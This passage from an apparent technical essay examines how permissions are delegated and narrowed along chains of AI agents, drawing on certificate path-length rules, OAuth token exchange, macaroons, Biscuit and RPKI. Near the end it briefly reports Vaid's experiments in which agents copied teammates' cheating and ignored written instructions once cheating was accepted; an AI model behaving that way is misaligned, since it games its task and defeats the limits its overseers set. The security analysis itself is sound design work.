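- Jobs often kept their private keys in ordinary files, protected only by file permissions, so that they could run without asking for a password.
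- It had no common language for restrictions. Each community had to devise one and get services to support it, whereas every service that accepted proxies had to understand the policy that passed on everything.
- It did not require a record of which parties had delegated to which. The extra part of a name could be an arbitrary number, so a service could count the links without knowing whose machines were involved.

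Tuecke and colleagues had considered adding such a record but could not agree on its contents. Some wanted only the names of the two parties at each link, while others wanted the full details of the delegation and a signed statement that the delegate had accepted it.

Barnes and colleagues later explained why they did not use proxy certificates on the web. Ordinary certificates have so many options that a proxy whose settings differ from its issuer's can have unintended effects. They also noted that software could attach a proxy to the wrong certificate if two certificates had the same public key. A delegated credential prevents this because the site's signature covers the site's whole certificate.

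Scientific grids, including the one that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, have since been moving from proxy certificates to access tokens. Globus ended support for its toolkit in January 2018. One reason for the move is that few people outside science used proxy certificates, so research groups had to maintain special software for them. Tokens also make it easier to give a job one specific permission, such as writing to a certain folder, instead of the user's whole identity.

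### Actors inside a token

The token exchange standard allows an access token to include a chain of delegations. A service that receives a token sends it to an authorisation server and asks for a new one to use with the next service. The request must include a token for the subject, the party on whose behalf the service is acting. It can also include one for the actor, the party that will do the work. Jones and colleagues explain that a request with only a subject token can only result in impersonation. If the request includes both tokens, the server may issue a new one that names both parties, but it does not have to.

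Many such tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are sets of named fields, usually with a signature. In the flight example, the airline's booking system might receive a token with these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "sub": "traveller@example.com",
  "scope": "bookings.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "airline-agent",
    "act": {
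      "sub": "agency-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "personal-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the system it is meant for, and its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The top-level "sub" is the subject, here the traveller. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, the airline's agent, and the earlier actors are nested inside it, with the first one deepest. The personal agent's token lists only that agent as actor. When the agency's agent exchanges that token for a new one, the authorisation server wraps another "act" around the first, and it does the same for the airline's agent.

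Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The airline may refuse the booking because the traveller's account is closed, or because the airline's own agent has no permission to sell tickets. It must not refuse because it distrusts the agency's agent, which the token lists as an earlier actor.

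Browsers and grid services check every link in a certificate chain, which they can do because each certificate has its own signature. The nested names in a token, however, are not signed separately, and the standard does not require the agency's agent to sign anything confirming its part. The airline therefore relies on the authorisation server to have checked each exchange and recorded the right names.

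A token can include a "may_act" field naming a party that may act for the subject, and the server can use it to decide whether to allow an exchange. The airline then has less to check, but a mistake by the server can affect every service that accepts its tokens. When a chain crosses three companies, they may also have no single server that they all trust. Jones and colleagues leave each deployment to decide whom to trust.

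Some published examples do not follow the standard. Red Hat, a software company, describes a demonstration in which a user called Alice delegates to an agent that summarises documents. Its sample token has the agent as "sub" and Alice inside "act". Under the standard, this means Alice is acting for the agent. Red Hat's system also uses every actor in the chain to decide on access, which the standard forbids.

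Red Hat reasonably wants each link to narrow what the next may do, and certificate chains show that checking every link can work. This check can also work with these tokens inside one organisation, where the same people control the tokens and the rules for reading them. But an outside service that followed the standard would look up the wrong party's permissions.

### Software, instance or user

Even a correctly ordered token does not establish what a name such as "agency-agent" refers to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of this problem at the IETF 127 meeting, in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE working groups. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) deals with the identity of running programs. According to Flanagan, OAuth has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one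 running instance of it.

Which of these a service needs depends on what it wants to do. An airline could use the software's name and version to block a release with a known fault. It would have to identify the instance to stop one hijacked copy without blocking thousands of others. It needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, but not to answer a question about departure times. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

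The OAuth group has also been discussing how a program should prove that a token is its own. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that many access tokens work for anyone who steals them. Tying a token to a cryptographic key means that a thief needs the key as well. OAuth already has one method for this, and in September 2026 the group discussed another that uses signed web requests. Either would make a stolen token harder to use, but the developer still has to choose whether the key identifies the software, by giving all copies of an agent the same key, or the instance, by giving each copy its own.

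Identifying the user reduces their privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company in the chain needs all of these facts. But if every service used the same identifier for the person, somebody might be able to piece the facts together.

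Bucci and colleagues doubt that the agent's own identity matters much for responsibility. They compare it to the serial number of a car that has hit someone from behind, which matters less to the victim than who was driving. An agent that exists for a few seconds cannot be held responsible, so responsibility depends on who gave it the task or supplied it. They also argue that no party needs to know the whole chain of delegation, because Alice can hold Bob responsible, Bob can hold Carol responsible, and so on down to whoever misused the permission.

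This would protect privacy, but it works only if every company in the chain keeps records and remains reachable. It also does not help a service reject a bad request before acting on it. One reason Tuecke and colleagues gave for tracing delegations on grids was that a service might have reason to refuse any chain that had passed through a machine it knew to be compromised.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet both needs. It notes that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain, and it proposes six sets of them. These range from disclosing the full chain to disclosing only the current actor, and they distinguish chains that parties only declare from chains that others can verify. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026)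 proposes a consistent way to write actors into different kinds of token and to mark each actor's type.

Both documents are proposals by individuals, at an earlier stage than the draft by Kasselman and colleagues that an IETF working group has adopted. Internet-Drafts lapse unless someone renews them. The April version of McGuinness's draft was set to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues is set to expire on 17 December.

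## Passing on fewer permissions than one holds

Naming every agent in a chain does not limit what any of them may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can record who delegated to whom but does not itself work out a smaller set of permissions at each link. The usual rule for limiting permissions is attenuation, which means a delegate may receive at most the permissions its delegator holds.

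Think of a permission as the set of requests that it would allow, and let Pᵢ be the set held by the i-th party in a chain. Attenuation requires that

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ

at every link, where ⊆ means "is contained in". It follows that Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction, adding one link at a time. However long the chain, the last agent cannot hold a permission that the principal did not give to the first.

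The two sets may also be equal, so a delegator that passes on all its permissions still follows the rule. Attenuation prevents permissions from growing, but somebody has to decide how far to reduce them.

### What a machine has to compare

One way to enforce attenuation is to compare each delegate's permissions with its delegator's. This requires a rule for every kind of limit. ArdurAI's *ADR-017* (2026), a design note from a small open-source project, proposes rules such as these:

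| Kind of limit | The delegate's limit is acceptable if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | the delegator's list includes every tool on it | "search", from "search, book" |
| Forbidden tools | it includes every tool on the delegator's list | "email, pay", from "pay" |
| Number of calls | it is no higher than the delegator's | 5, from 10 |
| Folder | it lies inside the delegator's folder | /trips/rome, from /trips |

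Two permissions can each have a clear meaning without either containing the other. For example, one might allow economy tickets up to €300, and the other might allow tickets in any cabin up to €200. A €250 economy ticket fits only the first, and a €150 business-class ticket fits only the second.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, requires limits to belong to a fixed set of types that software can compare by their structure. This is less flexible than letting developers write limits as arbitrary programs, but no general method can decide whether one arbitrary program allows only requests that another allows.

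The other approach is to keep every earlier condition and let delegates only add new ones. Any request that satisfies both C₁ and C₂ also satisfies C₁, so nobody has to compare the two. However, the relying party must be able to test every condition. Surapani and colleagues note that added restrictions work only if the service that checks them can interpret them. A photo site that doesn't recognize cabin classes cannot enforce a limit on them, and should refuse the request rather than skip the condition.

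### Name constraints on the web

Since the 1990s, the web PKI has had an optional form of attenuation called name constraints, which limit the names an intermediate CA may certify. CAs rarely used them. In *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (2013), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet and found 1,832 CA certificates that browsers trusted, of which only seven had name constraints.

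Certificate authorities (CAs) did not need unlimited power. *CAge* (Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) found that CAs commonly signed for sites in only a handful of top-level domains, such as .com or .de. It estimated that simple limits based on past behaviour could reduce the opportunities for attack nearly tenfold, while leaving 99% of what CAs did over six months unaffected.

There were several reasons to leave the limits out:

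- Some software did not support them. A CA that marked them as critical, as the certificate standard requires, risked cutting its customers off from visitors with such software. If it left the mark out, the software could ignore the limit.
- A commercial CA sells to anyone, so it cannot list its future customers' names in advance. The limits mainly suit an intermediate CA that serves a single organisation.
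- The limits are part of the certificate. An organisation that buys a new domain may need a new CA certificate before it can use the name.
- The CA and its customers bear these costs, while the benefit goes mostly to other websites, which are safer if the CA fails.

Browser makers have occasionally imposed limits themselves. In 2013, after an intermediate CA under the French government's root issued unauthorised certificates for Google's domains, Google restricted that root in Chrome to French top-level domains.

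The default probably mattered as much as the missing software support. Name constraints are optional, and leaving them out gives the broadest permission. An agent token would have the same weakness if omitting its list of tools granted access to all of them.

### Address blocks in internet routing

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) for internet routing made attenuation compulsory. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a network can announce someone else's addresses by mistake or on purpose. RPKI helps to catch such false announcements. Five regional registries certify which addresses each organisation holds, and an organisation can issue certificates for parts of its holding to others. The holder of an address block then signs a statement naming the network that may announce it.

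Every RPKI certificate must cover some addresses or other routing resources, and may cover only those its parent holds. Suppose a parent holds blocks 1 to 10 and its child's certificate claims 8 to 12. Under the original rule, the whole certificate is void, along with every certificate and statement that depends on it. The child loses even blocks 8 to 10, although nobody disputes its claim to them.

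This can happen without dishonesty. When addresses move from one organisation to another, the parent's certificate may shrink before the child gets a new one. A small mismatch near the top of the tree could then remove protection from many networks.

*Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Validation Reconsidered* (Huston, Michaelson and colleagues, 2018), published as RFC 8360, offers an alternative. The checking software keeps the overlap and issues a warning:

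valid blocks of child = claimed blocks ∩ valid blocks of parent = {8, 9, 10}

Under the new rule, a signed statement about block 9 remains valid, while one about block 11 fails. Both rules enforce attenuation, because neither lets the child use blocks 11 and 12, but they differ in how much legitimate authority an error removes. The IETF made the new rule optional, and it applies only to certificates that carry a new policy identifier.

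Designers of agent systems face the same choice. *AGENTCAP* (2026) follows the stricter approach and treats any request to widen a permission as malformed. This seems the better default for agents because a partly completed task may be worse than one never started, whereas each address block is useful on its own. If an agent asks for permission to book flights in both directions and silently receives permission for only one, the traveller may have no way home. An error at the handover lets the delegator correct the request before anyone spends money. Keeping the overlap makes more sense for limits such as a price cap, where the lower of two values still allows a complete booking.

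### Macaroons

A capability token is a credential that itself carries a permission, which its holder can narrow before passing the token on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential design for web services. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature that depends on both.

The signature comes from a function called HMAC, which uses one secret key instead of a key pair. HMAC(k, m) turns a key k and a message m into a short value of fixed length. Nobody can compute the value without k or recover k from the value.

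In the flight example, suppose that the traveller has an account with the airline, and that the airline's booking system keeps a secret key K. The chain could work like this:

1. The booking system creates a macaroon that allows its holder to buy tickets on the account. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, "booking-7431") and gives the identifier and s₀ to the traveller's app.
2. The app adds a fare cap by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "fare <= 300 EUR"). It gives the personal agent the identifier, the cap and s₁, but not s₀.
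3. The personal agent adds a cabin class by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "cabin = economy"), and passes the longer list and s₂ to the agency's agent.
4. The agency's agent adds an expiry time by computing s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 15:00"), and passes the result to the airline's agent.

Each signature serves as the key for the next one. The airline's agent ends up with this:

```
booking-7431
fare <= 300 EUR
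cabin = economy
time < 15:00
signature: s₃
```

When the agent tries to book, the booking system starts from K and recomputes the chain line by line. If the result equals s₃, nobody has changed or removed a caveat. The system then tests the request against each caveat. A business-class ticket for €1,400 at 14:03 meets the time limit but fails on fare and cabin, so the system refuses it.

To delete the cabin restriction, the airline's agent would need HMAC(s₁, "time < 15:00"), but it has only s₃ and cannot compute s₁ from it. It could add the line "fare <= 900 EUR" and compute a correct signature, but both caps would then apply, so the limit would stay at €300. The result is the same as under RFC 8360's overlap rule, although no software has to work out the overlap.

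A caveat can also require confirmation from another service, for example that the traveller has used a phone to approve the final price. The party adding the caveat includes a fresh key, encrypted so that the confirming service can read it. Once the traveller approves, the confirming service uses that key to create a second macaroon, which the agent submits with the first. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the service that accepts the request needs no direct relationship with the confirming service.

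Macaroons have weaknesses too. A restriction binds only the parties further down the chain. The agency's agent still holds s₂, so it could ignore the expiry time it added for others. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its caveats. The signatures do not show who added which line, so the booking system cannot tell whether the personal agent or the agency chose economy class. Only a party that knows K can check a macaroon, but K is also enough to create one with no restrictions, so the airline cannot safely share K with other companies.

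The example also depends on somebody having turned "cheap" into €300. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) automate a related step in *CAPMAS*, an agent system based on macaroons. Before any agent starts work, a small language model compares the user's request with descriptions of the available operations and puts the closest matches into the first macaroon. On systems with more than 3,100 operations, they report retrieving all the needed permissions for about 90% of test requests. But choosing the right operations is easier than choosing the right price, and a wrong choice at the start affects the whole chain.

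### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Its documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth*, describes a token as a chain of blocks. The issuer signs the first block together with a fresh public key, and the holder receives the matching private key. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with that key and includes another fresh public key for the next holder. Any service that has the issuer's public key can check the whole chain but cannot forge a token.

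Restrictions also have a common language. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), by the company behind the format, explains that a macaroon caveat is just a string of bytes, so every developer has to design a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules. The fare and cabin limits could look like this:

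```
check if fare($f), $f <= 300;
check if cabin("economy");
```

The service grants rights based only on the first block, so later blocks cannot add any. Every check in later blocks must also pass.

A developer can still undo this protection. ArdurAI's software, which is built on Biscuit, read the blocks and assembled its own list of permissions from them. If a later block contained a list of forbidden tools, the software replaced the earlier list with the new one. An agent could therefore remove every real prohibition by adding a block that forbade only a nonexistent tool. The project's function for creating tokens did check that permissions were narrowed, but any holder could write a block without using that function, and the tests did not cover this case. ArdurAI concluded that the software that receives a token has to do the checking.

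Public-key signatures take longer to compute than HMACs. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. Tests with agents show that this difference matters less with newer methods.

### AIP: a signed record of each handover

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds an Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit. A token for a chain of agents has three kinds of block. An authority block, signed by the person or system that starts the task, sets the allowed tools, budget, expiry time and maximum delegation depth. Each agent that delegates adds a delegation block, which names both parties, narrows the permissions and states a reason. The agent that does the work can add a completion block with its cost and a fingerprint of the result.

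In Prakash's example, a user's system allows web searches and email, with a budget of $5 and a time limit of 30 minutes. The orchestrating agent delegates to a research agent but allows it only searches and a budget of $1, giving a query about climate policy as the reason. The search service verifies both signatures and checks that the second block is no broader than the first. Unlike a macaroon, the token shows which agent added each restriction.

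Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, including using a tool outside the delegated permission, altering a token and presenting an expired one. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, and a system without authentication stopped none. The ordinary token failed on chains that were too long and on delegations with no stated reason because it has no rules against either. The tests therefore show that AIP enforces its own rules, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop attacks its designer did not think of.

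Creating, narrowing and checking the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of about 2.7 seconds in ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. All the tests ran on one computer, and Prakash had not tried AIP in a production system.

The design's stated limits matter more than its speed. A budget in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token. The checking software confirms that the budget is not negative but does not track spending, which Prakash leaves to the system running the agents. Each delegation must include a reason, but nothing checks that the reason is true. Completion blocks are the agent's own account of its work unless someone else also signs them. AIP also relies mainly on tokens expiring quickly rather than on revoking them.

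Niyikiza's draft has similar aims but uses JSON Web Tokens, which many services can already read. It also requires the agent making a request to prove that it holds the private key matching a public key in the last token.

### A central map of delegations

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep permissions in a central database of relationships, such as "Alice may view this folder" and "Alice has delegated to this agent", rather than in tokens that agents carry. Software between the agents and the services intercepts each action and checks the database to see whether it is allowed.

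They distinguish six types of delegation, which can be combined:

- Full delegation lets the agent do anything its delegator may do.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside a company's network.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many further handovers may follow.
- Temporal delegation applies only for a certain time.
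- Group delegation needs the approval of several people.

Ibrahim and Li describe a design in which an agent may open a folder only if a chain of valid delegations runs from a person who may open the folder to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. The design adds these two conditions to an organisation's existing rules without changing what people may do. They prove that, under stated assumptions about the existing rules, no agent can gain access without meeting both conditions.

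This is weaker than attenuation at every link. The proof limits each agent to what some person at the start of the chain may do, but does not compare the agent's permissions with its delegator's. As the tests are written, a sub-agent with a session in the right area could open a folder that its own delegator could not. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work and note that what counts as "narrower" depends on the field.

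They tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and about 786,000 relationships. Each run of the full system had 1,000 operations, four-fifths of them permission checks and the rest new delegations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. Adding agents to the same data raised the median by at most 32%, but it more than doubled the average in the largest cases because some checks were much slower. These tests measured only speed. The argument that the system is secure depends on the proof and on every action passing through the software that queries the database.

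### Narrowing by the holder or by a server

An agent can narrow a macaroon, Biscuit or AIP token without contacting its issuer, but with OAuth's token exchange it has to ask a server for a new token at each link in the delegation chain.

Supporters of offline narrowing often emphasise speed. Veski and colleagues report that narrowing a macaroon is 30 times faster than exchanging a token, and that their system halves the delay from delegation and uses up to three times less bandwidth. These savings matter in large systems with many short requests. Speed is a weak argument for most tasks, because a language model may take a second or more to decide what to do next, and a few extra milliseconds make little difference.

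A better argument for offline chains is that they do not depend on a shared server. The three companies in the flight example may have no server that they all trust, but they can all check signatures. An offline chain also keeps working when the issuer's server is down, and that server does not get a record of every handover. People and programs are also more likely to narrow permissions if they can do it easily, without asking anyone. When delegation is slow, they tend to share credentials instead, as website owners did with their private keys.

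The best argument for a server is that it can keep track of what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, and every link satisfies Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ, but together they can buy two items. In the same way, two copies of a macaroon with a €300 cap could pay for two €300 tickets. Attenuation limits each branch of a chain separately but does not limit their total.

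Enforcing a total limit across branches requires a shared record. Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent reserve part of the limit before it buys anything. They would have the system check and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same requirement a condition of its proof that delegation cannot increase authority.

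A server can also require agents to pass on fewer permissions than they hold. For example, it can refuse to issue a research agent a token that includes payments, whereas an offline token lets a careless agent pass on everything it holds. The server can also apply a policy change to the next request instead of waiting for old tokens to expire.

Another drawback of strict attenuation is that an orchestrating agent must hold every permission that any of its sub-agents will need, because each delegate's permissions must come from its delegator. An agent that only plans a trip would need permission to pay for it and read the traveller's passport details, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. With a server, the traveller could instead give those permissions directly to the agents that use them. A macaroon can reduce the problem with a caveat that requires the traveller's confirmation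 before any payment, but the planning agent would still hold a token for payments.

The two methods can be combined. In CAPMAS, agents narrow macaroons on their own, but services send each token to a central server for checking. This keeps handovers fast and gives one server a view of every request, but the system depends on that server whenever an agent acts. Across companies, agents could carry signed tokens that any service can check, and contact a shared record only for limits that several agents use up together. In the flight example, a token could carry the cabin class and expiry time, while the traveller's bank or card company kept the running total.

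Kolhe (2026), an employee of the identity company Okta, reported in March in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that no major identity provider supported macaroons or Biscuit natively, so most organisations' options are still limited. Kolhe argues that organisations can apply the same principles with their existing OAuth systems. In practice, this means asking a server for a narrower token at each link in the delegation chain.

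## Limits on how long a chain may grow

Attenuation stops permissions from growing along a chain but does not limit the chain's length. A thousand agents in a row could each pass on all the permissions they hold without violating it. Designers who want shorter chains need a separate depth limit, such as the one in the X.509 certificate format.

### The path-length constraint

A CA's certificate may contain a path-length constraint, which Cooper and colleagues define as the maximum number of intermediate CA certificates that may follow that certificate in a valid chain. The last certificate, normally a website's, does not count. A CA with a limit of 0 can therefore certify websites but cannot add another CA below itself. A certificate without the constraint sets no limit.

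To enforce these limits, the checking software keeps a counter, m. It starts at the number of certificates in the chain, leaving out the root. For every certificate except the last, the software then takes three steps:

1. It checks that m is greater than 0, and otherwise rejects the chain.
2. It subtracts 1 from m.
3. If the certificate contains a path-length constraint lower than m, it reduces m to that number.

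Suppose a root certifies Alpha CA with a limit of 1, Alpha certifies Beta CA with a limit of 0, and Beta certifies shop.example. This chain passes. It would fail if Beta instead certified Gamma CA and Gamma certified the shop, even if Beta wrote a limit of 5 into Gamma's certificate.

| Certificate | Limit in it | m in the chain without Gamma | m in the chain with Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 3 | 4 |
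| Alpha CA | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2, reduced to 1 | 4 − 1 = 3, reduced to 1 |
| Beta CA | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Gamma CA | 5 | | m is 0, so the chain fails |
| shop.example | none | last certificate, chain passes | |

The 5 in Gamma's certificate has no effect, because the software never raises m. A CA can lower the limit on the length of the chain below it, but cannot raise that limit above what the CAs higher up allow.

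The root does not count as part of the chain. Cooper and colleagues let software ignore any limit in the root's own certificate and apply its own limit to a particular root.

### When a CA certifies itself

A CA that replaces its key may sign a certificate for the new key with the old one, so that software that has only the old key will accept the new one. This certificate is called "self-issued" because its issuer and subject have the same name. Steps 1 and 2 do not apply to self-issued certificates, because otherwise a routine key change would count as a link and could invalidate chains below the CA. Step 3 still applies, so a self-issued certificate can lower the limit.

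Programmers have repeatedly got this exception wrong. Magnusson (2018) reported in *Path Length Constraint ignored for Root and any self-issued certificate* that OpenSSL, a widely used library for secure connections, also skipped step 3. In Magnusson's test, OpenSSL accepted a server certificate from "EvilCA" even though the root above had a limit of 0. The standard permits this, because software may ignore a root's limit. But OpenSSL also ignored limits in self-issued intermediate certificates, which violates the standard.

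BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, had the same fault. *Fix handling of pathLenConstraint on self-issued intermediates* includes a chain that the old code wrongly accepted. The chain runs from the root to a CA with a limit of 1, then a self-issued certificate that lowers the limit to 0, then another CA, and finally the end certificate. Correct software has m = 0 when it reaches the other CA and rejects the chain, but the old code skipped the reduction and still had m = 1.

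Some software has had the opposite problem. In *Stricter pathlen checks in OpenSSL 1.1.1 compared to 1.0.2?*, Lynch (2022) described a certificate that linked a root's old key to its new one and made a chain too long. An employee of the CA DigiCert asked in reply for the exact names on the certificates, since the exception applies only if a certificate's issuer and subject names match.

The exception also weakens a CA's control over the CAs below it. In *mozilla::pkix counts self-issued certificates in its enforcement of path length constraints*, the Mozilla contributor briansmith noted that an intermediate CA can effectively "clone" itself without involving the CA above it. If the CA above had required a key of at least 2,048 bits, the intermediate could issue itself a certificate for a shorter, weaker key. Mozilla's software counted self-issued certificates toward the path length limit,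 contrary to the standard. About two years later, briansmith closed the report without a change because no servers seemed to need the exception.

### Software that let anyone sign

Counting links achieves little if the software does not check whether each party had permission to add one. The extension that holds the path-length constraint also holds the mark that makes its subject a CA. Benham (2002), in *IE SSL Vulnerability*, showed that Internet Explorer did not check this mark properly. (Mike Benham is better known as the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike.)

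Benham ran the site www.thoughtcrime.org. An ordinary certificate for that site, signed by the CA VeriSign, was enough to sign another for www.amazon.com, and Internet Explorer accepted the result without a warning. Anyone with a valid certificate for any website who could intercept a user's connection could therefore pose as any other website. A user who opened the certificate details could have seen thoughtcrime.org in the chain, but only after the browser had sent the user's data.

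Internet Explorer 5 and 5.5 did not check whether the site was a certificate authority (CA). Version 6 rejected the chain if the site's certificate contained a statement, marked as critical, that the site was not a CA. If the certificate had no statement on the matter, version 6 accepted the chain, and VeriSign usually left the statement out. Netscape and Mozilla handled both cases correctly. According to The Register's *SSL defeated in IE and Konqueror*, the Konqueror browser had the flaw too. Microsoft confirmed that the fault was in Windows functions that many other programs also used to check certificates.

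Version 6 treated a missing statement as permission. Under the 2008 standard, a current certificate without the CA mark does not authorize its holder to sign other certificates. Yet a missing path-length constraint still means that a CA may have any number of CAs below it. Agent tokens need equally explicit rules for what a missing delegation field means. If two services interpret a missing field differently, one will accept a chain that the other rejects.

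### A number or a yes-or-no flag

In the late 1990s, an IETF working group designed the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), in which a certificate gives a permission directly to a key instead of tying the key to a name. SPKI therefore resembles agent delegation more closely than web certificates do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) records the group's debate about whether a delegator should be able to restrict further delegation.

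Some members wanted no control over delegation. They argued that someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out a private key, or run a program that signs requests for other people. A ban would therefore not stop delegation and might encourage worse security habits.

Others wanted a yes-or-no flag for whether a permission could be passed on. In their example, the US Commerce Department might authorise software manufacturers to declare their own encryption products exportable. The department would not let them pass that permission on, because it would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer.

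Others wanted a number, like the path-length constraint, to control how far a permission could spread. The original design used such a number, but the group replaced it with the flag. All three positions kept some supporters.

Ellison and colleagues accepted that the case for no control over delegation had "logical appeal". They replied that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. A key holder could still sign requests for others, but they thought a lack of network access might hinder this. Their reply is weak for AI agents, which are usually online and can easily relay another agent's requests.

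The flag still works for the Commerce Department's purpose. If a manufacturer lets a subcontractor use its key, the result still carries the manufacturer's key, and the manufacturer is still the party to the agreement. Similarly, an agent that may not delegate can relay requests from others, but the service will receive them as that agent's own. Although the flag cannot keep other parties out of the work, it ensures that the service can turn to a company it has dealt with directly.

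The group dropped the number partly because nobody could predict the right depth. A holder might always need one more link, for example to give a laptop a temporary key. In another of the group's examples, a firewall protects a military network and recognises only the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates access to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, and so on down to an enlisted soldier, who may use one kind of connection but may not pass that permission on. A numerical limit would have to fit the longest line of command, and somebody might have to change it whenever the department added a layer.

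### A shallow tree can hold thousands of agents

The other reason for dropping the number was that a limit on depth does not limit width. If every agent delegates to w others, and the chain may be d links deep, the total number of delegates is

N = w + w² + … + wᵈ

With 50 delegates each and a depth of two, this gives 50 + 2,500 = 2,550.

| Delegates per agent | Depth | Total delegates |
|---|---|---|
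| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 363 |
| 50 | 2 | 2,550 |
| 50 | 3 | 127,550 |

A limit of two would reject the single chain of ten agents but allow a tree of 2,550. If each agent failed 2% of the time, as in the earlier example of five links, about 51 of them would fail. Width also matters more for software than for people, because a program can start 50 copies of itself in moments, while a manager would have to find and hire 50 people.

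A depth limit also does nothing about the copying between teammates that Vaid found.

A delegator could instead limit the total number of delegates, but like any total across several branches, this limit would need a shared record.

### Asking agents not to delegate

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp (2026) argues against all hard limits, including SPKI's flag. Karp, a long-standing advocate of capability tokens, published the piece with the Decentralized Identity Foundation in September.

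One objection is that whoever sets a limit has to guess how other organisations work. A depth limit of three may suit every partner until one of them adds a second system to countersign each request. A rule about who may receive a permission can also fail when a partner reorganises.

Karp also points out that a depth limit can prevent a holder from narrowing its own permission. Suppose you may read and update a database, and your permission is already at the maximum depth. You want to run a search with a program you only partly trust. You would like to give it read-only permission, but that would add a link, which the limit forbids. You may then be tempted to hand over your own credential. The program could then change the database in your name, and the log would not show which of you did it.

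People who cannot share a credential can still relay requests for one another, so Karp expects them to get around most bans. Some website owners have uploaded their private keys to content delivery networks, which supports this prediction.

Karp would replace the ban on delegation with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", or with a policy on when to delegate. A holder who needs to break the policy gives a reason, and the system allows the delegation and logs it. Administrators can then see who made exceptions and where the policy needs to change. Karp reasons that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs.

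A request with logged exceptions seems sensible for people in a company, because a manager can question them and they can lose their jobs for abusing an exception. It is less convincing for AI agents, which in Vaid's experiments often ignored written instructions after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for almost any exception, and a log entry comes too late if the delegate has already sent the money. The approach therefore suits reversible actions, provided someone reads the log.

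A system can keep a limit and still meet some of Karp's objections. It could let holders narrow a permission for their own software without using up a link, or count only the links between organisations. A partner could then add an internal step without exceeding the limit. This would resemble the exception for self-issued certificates and carry similar risks. Programmers could implement it wrongly, and an organisation could create any number of agents under its own name. The checking software would also need reliable evidence of which agents belong to which organisation.

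### Endless chains in internet routing

Software that checks a chain has to do work for every link, and other parties decide how many links to add. This became a problem in RPKI, the certificate system for internet addresses. An RPKI validator starts from the regional registries and follows the certificates downwards, contacting the servers where each certificate authority (CA) publishes its data. A CA can delegate only addresses it holds, but this rule does not limit the chain's length, because an attacker can repeatedly delegate the same addresses to itself, with a new server each time.

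*Improving the resiliency of RPKI Relying Party software* (2021), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a test in which a server created each new child certificate on demand, so the chain never ended. Some validators stopped at a maximum length, such as 12, 32 or 100, but others had no limit. Cloudflare acknowledged this fault in its own validator in *Infinite certificate chain depth results in OctoRPKI running forever* (2021).

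A long but finite chain can also do damage if the servers are slow. *Stalloris* (2022) found that the validator Routinator would wait up to 300 seconds at each level. A chain of 288 levels could hold it up for

300 × 288 = 86,400 seconds = 24 hours

Meanwhile the validator could not finish updating its data. If its existing data expired, networks that relied on the validator could lose their protection against false routing announcements.

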